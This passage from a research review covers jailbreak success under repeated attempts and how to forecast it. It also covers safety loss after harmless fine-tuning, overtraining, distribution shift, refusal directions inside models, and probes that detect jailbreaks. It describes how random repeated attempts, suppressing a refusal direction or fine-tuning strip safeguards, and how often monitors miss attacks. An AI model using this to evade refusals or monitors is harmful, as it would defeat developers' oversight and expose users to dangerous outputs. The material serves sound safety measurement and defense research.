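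Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, explains the exponential decline more simply, as a result of small test sets. Every finite set has a hardest request. Once all the others have succeeded, the refused share falls exponentially at a rate set by that one request, much as it did in the example with three groups. Biroli made 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests and recalculated the curve for random subsets of the requests. The curves for smaller subsets became exponential sooner.

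Test-set size could also explain the contrast between strong and weak models. Against a weak model, even the hardest request succeeds fairly soon, so the experiment is more likely to capture the exponential part of the curve. Biroli did not reanalyze Halder and colleagues' data, so the question remains open. Repeating their experiment with many more requests would help to settle it. The exponential decline should begin at about the same number of attempts if the minimum chance is a property of the model under attack, and later if the minimum comes from the test set.

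Judge errors are another possible cause. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* notes that if a judge wrongly flags a share f of safe answers, the chance of at least one false alarm in k attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^k. Every request then appears to have a success chance of at least f on each attempt, which produces an exponential decline even if some requests are perfectly safe.

This probably happened in part of Biroli's data. With a judge model called Granite Guardian, the curve for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct became exponential after about 100 attempts. Biroli checked a sample of answers by hand, and of the 97 that only Granite had flagged on the 20 hardest requests, 2 were harmful. Granite's false alarm rate on these requests was about 1.4%, which gives a request a 76% chance of at least one false success within 100 attempts. With the stricter judge model from the HarmBench collection, the hardest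 requests still had not succeeded after 10,000 attempts.

### A barrier for each request

Biroli also disputes the power law itself. In Biroli's model, each request has a barrier E = −log p, where p is the attack's chance of success. A barrier of 4.6 means a chance of 1 in 100, and a barrier of 9.2 means 1 in 10,000. The term "barrier" comes from physics, where the chance that a particle crosses an energy barrier falls exponentially with the barrier's height.

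The full model splits the barrier into a part that is fixed for each request and a part that varies at random between attempts. The varying part shrinks as the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses words, rises. Five parameters describe the average and spread of the fixed part, the average and spread of a quantity that governs the varying part, and the correlation between the two. The physical picture also includes a hyperplane, or flat boundary, between safe and unsafe states inside the network.

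The refused share depends almost entirely on the mean and spread of the combined barrier. Biroli approximates the barrier's distribution across requests with a bell curve, which makes p log-normal, and the refused share becomes:

refused share after k attempts = average over E of exp(−k × e^(−E))

A log-normal density falls faster than any power of p as p approaches zero. This leaves too few extremely hard requests for a power law to hold, so the curve keeps getting steeper on a log-log plot.

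A short experiment may not show the difference. The table compares a power law with a log-normal model whose barriers have a mean of 4.1 and a spread of 1.7, close to the values Biroli fitted to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The log-normal figures come from numerical integration.

| Attempts per request | Still refused, power law (1 + k/10)^(−0.5) | Still refused, log-normal model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71% | 73% |
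| 100 | 30% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | 3.2% | 0.21% |

This power law arises if the density of p is proportional to p^(−0.5) × e^(−10p), which gives about 3.6% of requests a success chance below 1 in 10,000. In the log-normal model, only 0.13% of requests are that hard. With 400 requests, the power-law model predicts that about 121 would still be refused after 100 attempts each, and the log-normal model predicts about 125, a difference that could easily be chance. After 10,000 attempts each, the predictions are about 13 and 1.

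Biroli's measurements favor a curve that keeps steepening. Under a power law, the local exponent (the curve's steepness at a given number of attempts) would settle at a fixed value. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the HarmBench judge, it instead rose steadily from 0.13 at 30 attempts to 0.65 at 3,000. The barrier model gives 0.13 and 0.63 at the same points. No request accounted for more than half of the refused share in this range, so the rise wasn't due to a single very hard request.

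An early rise in the local exponent is compatible with a power law. For the power law in the table, the local exponent rises from 0.25 at 10 attempts to 0.45 at 100, then levels off at 0.5. Biroli found no sign of leveling off, but a power law with a larger exponent could still begin beyond 3,000 attempts.

An early sign of this problem appeared in 2024, when Hughes and colleagues used power laws to forecast success rates at larger numbers of attempts. Their forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final rates. A rising exponent would cause such errors, but so would a small test set.

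### Forecasts from few attempts to many

Despite this bias, those forecasts were fairly accurate. Hughes and colleagues fitted power laws to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate after 7,200 to 10,000, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points.

Schaeffer and colleagues proposed fitting the distribution of p, the chance that a single attempt at a request succeeds, instead of fitting the curve. The main difficulty is that a request with no successes in 100 attempts might have a success chance of 1 in 200 or 1 in a million. The fitted distribution estimates how many requests of each kind there are. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this method had about a tenth of the relative error of fitting the curve directly.

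Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, applied the idea to jailbreaks. They assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose density near zero is proportional to p^(a−1). The refused share then approaches a power law with exponent a. To forecast N attempts from n, they start from the refused share that they have already measured:

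refused share after N attempts ≈ refused share after n attempts × (n/N)^a

For example, if 40% of requests remain after 100 attempts and a is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 40% × 0.1^0.4, or about 16%.

They tested the method on 159 requests, with two models, two judges and three ways of generating attempts. Using only the first 100 attempts per request, they forecast the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. These forecasts are predictions of values, the most demanding kind of prediction. A naive method had an average error of 12.04 points, because it assumed that any request without a success so far would never succeed.

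The errors look larger relative to the share of requests refused. In one case the true success rate was 92.6% and the forecast was 89.4%, so the forecast overstated the refused share by about 43%. Nine of the twelve forecast success rates were too low and two were too high. If the true curve steepens as Biroli describes, a fixed exponent should produce forecasts that are too low.

Feng and colleagues also found that one way of generating attempts had a lower success rate than another on the first try but a higher one by the fifteenth. Comparing attacks by single attempts can therefore mislead a developer about which is the greater threat.

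*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that the Beta distribution could not describe a set of requests in which some succeeded on nearly every attempt and many failed on all 100.

Biroli compared the barrier model with the Beta distribution and a power law over a longer range, using data from up to 100 attempts per request to predict the refused share at up to 10,000 attempts. In the table, an error factor of 2 means that a forecast was typically double or half the true share.

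| Model | Judge | Barrier model | Beta distribution | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | HarmBench | 1.04 | 1.55 | 2.62 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | HarmBench and Granite agree | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | HarmBench | 1.07 | 1.72 | 1.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | HarmBench and Granite agree | 1.05 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

With Granite alone, the barrier model's error factor was about 1.2 for both models, still lower than for the other two methods. It also predicted results more accurately than the Beta distribution for requests that Biroli had left out of the fit.

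To fit the barrier model, however, Biroli collected 300 answers to each of the 100 attempts, or 30,000 answers per request, three times as many as in the 10,000-attempt experiment. The comparison is therefore good evidence about the shape of the curve, but it doesn't show that using the barrier model would save a developer work.

The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models. Biroli fitted the barrier model to five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters but ran the 10,000-attempt test on only two, both from the Qwen2.5 family. Most of the attempts changed the numbers that represent the request inside the network, which an attacker who can only type prompts cannot do. In a smaller test with typed variations of the request, the barriers followed the same kind of distribution but with different parameters.

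A separate test supports splitting the barrier into two parts. Biroli used only data collected at a temperature of 1 to predict success at four other temperatures. The errors were 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than those of a simpler version in which temperature affects the whole barrier. The physical picture therefore added a testable prediction that the bell-curve approximation alone could not have made.

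### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Developers also face many different queries that users send only once. They may test a thousand queries before release, while users will send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast how likely the riskiest query in a large batch is to produce a particular harmful output.

They estimate this chance, p, for every test query and keep the ten highest values. They then use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maximums, to predict how the highest value should grow with the number of queries. Under their assumptions, −log p for the worst query falls as a power of that number. If it is 8 for the worst of 100 queries and 6 for the worst of 1,000, it should be 4.5 for the worst of 10,000 and about 3.4 for the worst of 100,000. Between 100 and 100,000 queries, the worst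 query's p would rise from about 0.03% to about 3.4%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more than a factor of ten.

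Those tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is often tiny. In a smaller, more realistic test, the researchers repeatedly sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of information. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about behavior such as seeking power, where the average error in the highest probability was 0.05.

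In the exact-sentence tests, an alternative that Jones and colleagues call log-normal did worse than their own method. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a model too early.

This result doesn't conflict with Biroli's. Biroli's model assumes that p is log-normal, whereas Jones and colleagues tested an alternative in which −log p is log-normal. The two forecasts also depend on opposite ends of the range of difficulty. The share of requests still refused after many attempts depends on the requests least likely to succeed, while the worst query in a large batch is the one most likely to succeed.

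Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries resemble those that users will send later, and that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers. They checked forecasts for batches up to about a thousand times larger than the test set. Forecasts for billions of queries would extrapolate much further, and nobody has checked their accuracy at that scale.

### What the models take from data

Like the mixture theory of Wolf and colleagues, these models average over hidden types, in this case requests of different difficulty. Repeated failures change the weights of these types, much as a prompt does in the mixture theory. After k failures, each type's original weight is multiplied by (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds on that type, so the hardest requests make up a growing share of those that remain.

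The attacker in these models is weaker than the one in the proofs about classifiers, because it draws attempts at random and learns nothing from failure. A forecast for 10,000 random attempts therefore isn't an upper bound on what someone could achieve with 10,000 carefully chosen ones.

Almost everything else comes from data, because no one can yet calculate the exponent or the mean barrier from a model's size or training. A developer has to measure them again for each new model. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted values may change with the set of requests, the attack method or the judging method. Biroli's parameters also depend on the judge. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the mean barrier was 3.1 with Granite as the judge and 6.5 with HarmBench, which correspond to success chances of about 1 in 22 and 1 in 690.

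The barrier model can still describe what safety training changes. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the mean barrier was 0.7 before instruction tuning and 4.4 after it, so the typical success chance fell from about 49% to 1.2%. The spread of barriers across requests also increased more than fivefold. The theory did not predict either change. With a wide spread, some requests remain easy to attack, but others are very hard and can withstand many more attempts.

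Agreement between judges doesn't guarantee that the forecasts describe real harm. Biroli's manual check included 96 answers that both judges had rated safe, and 3 of them were harmful. The experiment had about 3.8 million such answers. If 3% of those were harmful, the judges together missed about four times as many harmful answers as they caught.

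## Linear models of fine-tuning and distribution shift

Language models also fail when nobody is attacking them. Fine-tuning a chatbot on a company's harmless documents can make it worse on other topics or less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Theorists have studied such failures in linear networks, where they can follow the effect of each training step exactly.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

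A pretrained network consists of a feature extractor, which turns an input into a list of useful quantities, and a last layer, which combines them into an answer. To adapt the network to a new task, a developer can train only a new last layer or fine-tune all the weights. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared these options in a two-layer linear model. The matrix B is the feature extractor and the list v is the last layer:

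prediction = v · Bx

Pretraining has found a good B, but v starts at zero or at random values. The new training inputs cover only some of the possible directions of x. As with the weights in overparameterized regression, each training step changes B only in those directions. An input perpendicular to all the training inputs therefore keeps its old features. But all inputs share v, which training fits to the changed features, so it works poorly with the unchanged ones.

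Suppose the right answer is x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has learned this sum as its only feature. In the new training data, x₂ is always zero. Training only the last layer sets its weight v to 1, which gives the right answer for every input. Full fine-tuning from v = 0 increases both v and the feature's coefficient on x₁ until their product is 1. By then, v is about 0.79 and the feature is 1.27x₁ + x₂. The model predicts x₁ + 0.79x₂, which is correct on the training data but 21% too low for inputs where only x₂ is nonzero.

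Stopping early doesn't help in this example, because v rises toward 0.79 and never reaches 1. Kumar and colleagues proved more generally that the error outside the training directions stays above a fixed level throughout fine-tuning. Their remedy is to train the last layer first and then all the weights. In the example, v is already 1 when full fine-tuning begins, so there is no error left to correct and the weights stay the same. The proof for this remedy assumes perfect pretrained features.

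They tested the idea on image classifiers with ten distribution shifts, such as training on sketches and testing on photographs:

| What the developer trains | Average accuracy without a shift | Average accuracy after a shift |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Last layer first, then all weights | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The exceptions also fit the theory. Full fine-tuning beat training only the last layer on the two test sets that closely imitated the training data, where the shift was small. Some developers already used the two-step method, but not to improve robustness, so the improvement in robustness counts as a successful prediction of the direction of the method's effect.

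The evidence for the mechanism is weaker. On a set of animal pictures, full fine-tuning changed the features of in-distribution images only about 13% more than the features of shifted images. In the linear model, features in directions absent from the training data don't change at all. Real shifted images probably share many directions with the training images, so the linear model exaggerates the contrast.

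### From images to text

*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) extended the theory to text-classification transformers by treating fine-tuning as a small step in a linearized network. In the paper's formula, the change in an input's features is proportional to the model's errors on the training examples and to the size of the last layer's weights. The resulting change in the output is proportional to the square of that size.

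Training the last layer first protects the features in two ways. It leaves smaller errors to correct, and it enlarges the last layer's weights, so a smaller change in the features produces the same change in the output. Experiments on several text datasets supported this analysis. The larger weights can make the model's predicted probabilities less accurate, but a simple rescaling corrects them.

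Kumar and colleagues' theorem applies less directly to chatbots. The error it describes is caused by an untrained last layer, but a developer who fine-tunes a chat model normally keeps its last layer, which already turns the network's internal activity into words. Fine-tuning on harmless data can still badly damage a chat model, particularly its refusals.

### Safety loss after harmless fine-tuning

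*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier findings that fine-tuning on innocuous, general-purpose data partly removes a model's safeguards. The model may no longer be able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still be able to but refuse less often. The theory of feature distortion, loosely extended to chat models, suggests the second explanation. Harmful requests are unlike the new training data, so the model's features for them should mostly survive, while the parts of the network that use those features change.

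The largest test is *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which used five harmless datasets to make 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 34% to 59% after light fine-tuning on general instructions, and up to 84% after fine-tuning of all its weights.

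Before any fine-tuning, the researchers trained linear probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the model's internal activity. They then applied the probes unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. The table gives the typical separation between the two kinds of request as a share of the separation in the original model.

| Where the probe reads the activity | Versions that kept refusing | Versions that refused less |
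|---|---|---|
| End of the request | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Just before the answer | 0.87 | 0.38 |

Even the versions that complied with most harmful requests registered them as harmful. But just before the answer, harmful requests looked more like harmless ones, and this change was larger in versions that complied more (rank correlation −0.87).

This agrees with the second explanation, except that the features moved, whereas the linear model keeps them fixed. At the end of the request, the internal activity of the less cautious versions shifted by about half the original distance between harmful and harmless requests, though the probe could still tell them apart. A probe also can't show whether the model uses the information it detects. The result also fits another explanation, one of several listed in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), that safety training mainly affects the first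 few tokens of an answer, so further training can easily undo it.

The effect of fine-tuning on refusal depended heavily on the kind of data. General instructions usually weakened refusal, medical questions never weakened it by as much as ten points, and mathematics problems did so in only one of the eight models. Earlier work had found that examples with lists or mathematical formats were among the most harmful, but it compared individual examples, so the finding may not hold for a whole dataset of mathematics problems.

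### A theory of safety loss that uses curvature

Fine-tuning affects safety more than the simplest geometric model predicts, as *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out. The geometric model assumes that fine-tuning updates point in random directions. If refusal depends on 1,000 directions in the space of a language model's 10 billion weights, a random update has only about one ten-millionth of its squared length in those directions, so it should hardly affect refusal. The paper proves a version of this result.

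Their alternative allows the update to change direction. Fine-tuning starts out perpendicular to the sensitive directions, but the curvature of the new task's loss bends its path toward them. If γ measures this bending, the drift after training time t grows at least as fast as γt². The loss of safety grows as the square of the drift, multiplied by the curvature λ in the sensitive directions:

loss of safety ≥ constant × λγ²t⁴

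Doubling the training time would multiply this bound by 16. The law covers only early training, and the simplest form of the proof assumes that the original model is perfectly aligned.

Cao and colleagues' measurements don't follow this curve over a whole training run. In one set of runs that ended with weakened refusal, compliance had typically risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points after 25 of 200 steps. If the fourth-power law had held throughout, the rise by then would have been about 0.005 points. The comparison is rough, because the theory measures safety by the probabilities of good answers, not by a compliance rate. The law may still describe the first few steps, but a developer couldn't use it to forecast the rest of the run.

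*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* calls safety loss "structurally inevitable" when the theory's conditions hold. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, 54 of the 138 versions largely kept their refusals. This result is consistent with the theory if γ was small for those datasets, but predicting it would require measuring γ before fine-tuning.

### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

The original model's pretraining also affects how much damage fine-tuning does. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining. (Jacob Springer led this study, and Max Springer the one on geometry.) The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after instruction tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3%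 worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion on a test of following instructions, and about 2% worse on a test of reasoning. They call this catastrophic overtraining.

The effect did not appear in a model with 7 billion parameters, also trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. This isn't strong evidence that larger models are immune, because the effect appeared in OLMo-1B beyond about 2,500 tokens per parameter, and the larger model had received only about 430. If the effect depends on this ratio, it would begin at around 17 trillion tokens for the larger model.

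The paper's linear theory came after this observation, as an explanation. Its two-layer linear network learns a task made up of d separate features with different strengths. Training from small starting weights picks up the strongest feature first and then the weaker ones in turn. Each new feature of strength s reduces the pretraining error by s². But it also requires larger weights, which make later changes more harmful. If random noise with variance γ² then disturbs every weight (γ here is just the size of the noise), the feature adds 2dγ²s to the error. The net effect of learning it is:

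change in error after the disturbance = 2dγ²s − s²

With 100 features and γ = 0.05, 2dγ² is 0.5:

| Strength of the new feature | Error removed by learning it | Error added by the disturbance | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | +0.0625 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | +0.04 |

Longer pretraining always helps the undisturbed network, but it hurts the disturbed one once the remaining features are weaker than 0.5. With larger disturbances, the harm starts earlier in pretraining.

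Fine-tuning has a similar effect in the theory. It changes each feature the network has learned from its old strength to the strength the new task needs, and leaves unlearned features at zero. A longer-trained network has learned more features, so fine-tuning can damage more of them. A feature does net harm to the original task only if the new task needs it at more than twice its old strength. The paper calls overtraining inevitable without a penalty on large changes, but the theorem requires a mismatch of roughly this size for all the weaker features. A penalty delays the turning point but makes the network somewhat worse at the new task.

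### Tests of the overtraining result

The later saved copies of OLMo-1B had trained for longer, but also at lower learning rates. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, as pretraining goes on. To remove this second difference, Springer, Goyal and colleagues trained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and ended every run at a learning rate of zero. The models with more pretraining lost more performance from the same amount of random noise, and from fine-tuning at the same learning rate.

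Choosing the best fine-tuning rate for each model eliminated overtraining on some tasks but not on others. A lower rate does less damage, but the model may learn too little of the new task.

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) independently found that later pretraining checkpoints of several models forgot more during fine-tuning. They attribute this to the falling learning rate rather than to the number of tokens alone. In SmolLM3-3B, whose developers held the rate constant for most of pretraining, sensitivity to noise stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose sharply, and forgetting increased at the same point. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Their account also doesn't fully explain the small models that all finished at a learning rate of zero, although the longer runs probably spent more steps at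 low rates.

A standard approximation shows why sensitivity matters. Near the end of pretraining, the slope of the loss is close to zero, so the damage from a change in the weights depends mainly on curvature:

increase in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × (size of the change)² × (curvature in its direction)

A sharply curved model forgets more than a flatter one that moves the same distance. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pretraining models with a method that favors flatter regions. The method reduced forgetting by 80% in a 60-million-parameter model fine-tuned on computer code, and by 31% in a billion-parameter model fine-tuned on mathematics, where it was applied briefly at the end of pretraining. The team overlaps with that of the original study, so its finding that sensitivity grows with ordinary pretraining is not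 an independent replication. But changing curvature directly gives better evidence about the cause of forgetting than observing that curvature and forgetting increase together.

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) found further evidence at a larger scale in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They kept the learning rate constant while pretraining models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. These base models had a higher pretraining loss than models trained with a falling rate, but after fine-tuning they scored on average 0.3 and 1.1 points higher, respectively, than the best alternatives.

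*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that overtraining harmed copies of OLMo-1B less when the training objective changed gradually between pretraining and fine-tuning, or when some pretraining text was kept in the fine-tuning data. The original theory correctly describes growing sensitivity, but it leaves out the learning-rate schedule, which may be the main cause of that sensitivity in large models. A developer who relied on the theory alone might cut pretraining short when a different schedule would have worked better.

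### Accuracy before and after a shift

Distribution shifts also affect models whose weights stay the same. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) compared the accuracy of thousands of image classifiers on familiar and shifted data. It converted each accuracy to a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so that 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale, the results for many shifts fell almost exactly on a straight line. For 219 models trained on ImageNet and tested on a newly collected version of it, the line explained 99.6% of the variation. Changing a model's design or the amount of training data moved it along the line but rarely off it.

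Earlier studies had already found such lines, so the theory again came afterward. It uses the Gaussian mixture from the proofs about linear classifiers. The shift multiplies the class centers by α and the noise by γ, and also moves the centers a distance β in a random direction. In many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the weights of any classifier trained beforehand, so the β term almost vanishes. This leaves:

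z after the shift ≈ (α/γ) × z before the shift

If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a classifier with 84.1% accuracy falls to 75.8%, and one with 97.7% falls to 91.9%.

The model also predicts when the linear relationship between accuracy on the original and shifted data should break down. If the noise in the original data is stronger in some directions than in others, adding equal noise in every direction affects equally accurate classifiers differently. When Miller and colleagues added equal noise in every direction to CIFAR-10 images, the line explained 44% of the variation. It explained 93% when the noise was stronger in the directions where the images vary more. They made the second kind of noise to test the theory, so this result confirms a prediction made beforehand.

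Accuracy before a shift also poorly predicted accuracy after it on images of breast tissue from different hospitals, where models with 95% accuracy before the shift scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% after it. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the fine-tuning method changed the relation between the two accuracies. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong training labels combined with irrelevant features can reverse the trend, so that models with higher accuracy before a shift do worse after it. They also proved a lower bound on a linear classifier's error after a shift under these conditions.

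There is less evidence for language models. Miller and colleagues cite a similar straight line for question-answering systems on newly collected versions of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) notes that language models that do better on their fine-tuning task also tend to do better on related datasets. It treats this tendency as predictable enough to remove its effect before comparing results across datasets. This supports a positive relation but doesn't establish that it is linear. It is also unclear which test would count as familiar data for a general chatbot, since its pretraining text covers so many subjects.

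### Why an attacker makes prediction harder

Simplified theories without an attacker have predicted mechanisms and remedies more successfully than most theories with an attacker. Training the last layer first helped both image and text classifiers, and pretraining that ended in a flatter region of the loss reduced forgetting in language models. By contrast, attacks calculated from the linear transformer failed to control even small GPT-2-style models, and the square-root rule for attack length remains unproven in chat models.

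Part of the reason is that an ordinary shift doesn't depend on the weights of the model it affects. In the Gaussian example, if the centers move a distance β = 0.5 in a random direction in 10,000 dimensions, with noise of 1, a classifier's z typically changes by only 0.005. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction and lower z by 0.5 with a move of the same length, a hundred times as much. A classifier with 97.7% accuracy before the shift then falls to 81.6% instead of 91.9%, while another that was equally accurate may lose much less because the attacker didn't target it. Miller and colleagues note that an attacker's choice of shift can destroy the straight line.

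The fairly accurate forecasts for repeated jailbreak attempts support this explanation, because the attacker in those models also acts at random.

Theories of fine-tuning also use quantities that are easier to match to a real language model than the attacker's limit ε. Researchers can count pretraining tokens and measure changes in weights directly, but they still can't calculate in advance how much a new dataset will change the weights that matter for safety. A forecast for harmless data doesn't extend to deliberately poisoned data, because someone who chooses the training examples can steer the change in weights, much as an attacker chooses a change to the input.

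## Evidence from inside models on whether refusal is linear

Cao and colleagues' probes detected harmful requests in a model's internal activity but didn't show whether the decision to refuse is linear. The proofs about linear classifiers apply most directly to jailbreaks if the boundary between answering and refusing is roughly flat.

### Activations, directions and probes

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations. In Llama 3 8B the list has 4,096 numbers, so it is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A direction in this space is a fixed pattern of change across all the numbers. There is good evidence that models represent many concepts as directions, such as whether a text is in French. The further a point lies along the direction, the more strongly the concept is represented.

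A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations. If h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant, then:

probe's estimate = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The estimate is 50% wherever w · h + b is zero, and these points form a flat boundary perpendicular to w. To test whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers change the activations and see whether the model behaves differently.

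### One direction or several

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found in each a single direction that largely governed refusal. Suppressing it made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model with the direction strengthened declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. In a preliminary analysis, jailbreaks that append a string of tokens also appeared to weaken this direction, which suggests that typed attacks can work by weakening it.

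A year later, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that many other directions also control refusal. In every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions that could be mixed in any positive amounts, forming a cone, and still control refusal. They also found several directions that were independent in a stricter sense, because suppressing one hardly changed how strongly the others appeared in any layer. They conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal.

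The cones are evidence against a single internal cause of refusal, but the boundary could still be flat, because the model could combine several causes linearly. Suppose a model refuses whenever x + y is greater than 1, where x measures how dangerous the topic is and y measures signs of bad intent. Raising x, y or both can cause a refusal, yet the boundary is a straight line.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. It measured their similarity by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Even so, strengthening any of the directions had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse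 more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing information.

A flat boundary would produce this pattern. Adding the same change to every prompt's activations moves every prompt's score by the same amount, so harmless prompts near the boundary cross it too. A push along a direction that has a cosine of 0.5 with the perpendicular to the boundary is half as effective as a push of the same size along the perpendicular, so doubling it produces the same effect. However, when Joad and colleagues suppressed the direction for safety refusals, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety, so those refusals must depend partly on something else.

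Models also seem to have one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, according to a 2025 finding by Zhao and colleagues described in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still registers the request as harmful, much as Cao and colleagues found after fine-tuning. A monitor that reads the activations might therefore catch a jailbreak that the model fails to refuse.

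### Probes on 35 jailbreak techniques

If all jailbreaks worked by changing the same linear feature, a probe trained on some techniques should recognize successful attacks that use others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested this with 10,800 jailbreak attempts that used 35 techniques. Their probes used only activations from the end of the prompt to predict whether the attempt would succeed. In an early version of the study, Kirch, Field and Casper report these accuracies for Gemma-7B-IT, a chat model from Google, where guessing would give 50%:

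| Probe | Techniques included in training | Techniques left out of training (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 93% | 64% |
| Nonlinear (a small neural network) | 87% | 59% |

The later version covers five models. Accuracy on techniques included in training was above 80% for three of them and at least 70% for the other two. On techniques left out of training, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many individual results were worse than guessing. Transfer was consistently better for a Mistral model without specific safety training.

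Part of the drop may occur because the probes learned to recognize particular jailbreak techniques, which would not help with a new technique. On Gemma, one technique succeeded 83% of the time, while 26 of the 35 succeeded no more than about 10% of the time. Judging from these rates, a probe that recognized only the technique would be right about three-quarters of the time on the mixed test set, without detecting anything that makes a particular attempt succeed. Kirch and colleagues found that the activations of jailbreak prompts cluster by technique, which is consistent with this explanation.

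The results are strong evidence against a single linear feature that these probes could have found. They are weaker evidence that the relevant features are nonlinear, because the nonlinear probe transferred no better than the linear one. Kirch and colleagues base the claim of nonlinearity on experiments in which they used the probes to decide how to change the activations. Changes guided by the nonlinear probe reduced Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 17% to 6%, while changes guided by the linear probe reduced it to 12%. They acknowledge that a universal feature might exist in a form their probes could not detect.

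### Detecting unfamiliar attacks

More recent detectors have had high success rates, but many of the tests used attacks similar to those in training. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) found that classifiers could separate jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones using the activations of eight models. Some of these were base models, which have no safety training to bypass, so the classifiers were probably detecting the unusual wording of jailbreaks as much as any effect on refusal.

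They then took a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safeguards and skipped the layers where a prompt looked most like a jailbreak. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, counting garbled answers as stopped, and preserved normal answers to 94 of 100 ordinary prompts. The test jailbreaks came from the same collection as the training data, and none came from automated optimization.

While developing a monitor for its Gemini models, Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). It then tested them on harder cases, which were published jailbreaks absent from the training data and requests that another model had disguised as part of a story.

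| Probe | Jailbreaks missed | Disguised requests missed | False alarms on harmless security conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 70.5% | 47.6% | 8.2% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 3.0% | 14.2% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe chosen for further tests | 2.4% | 42.5% | 11.5% |

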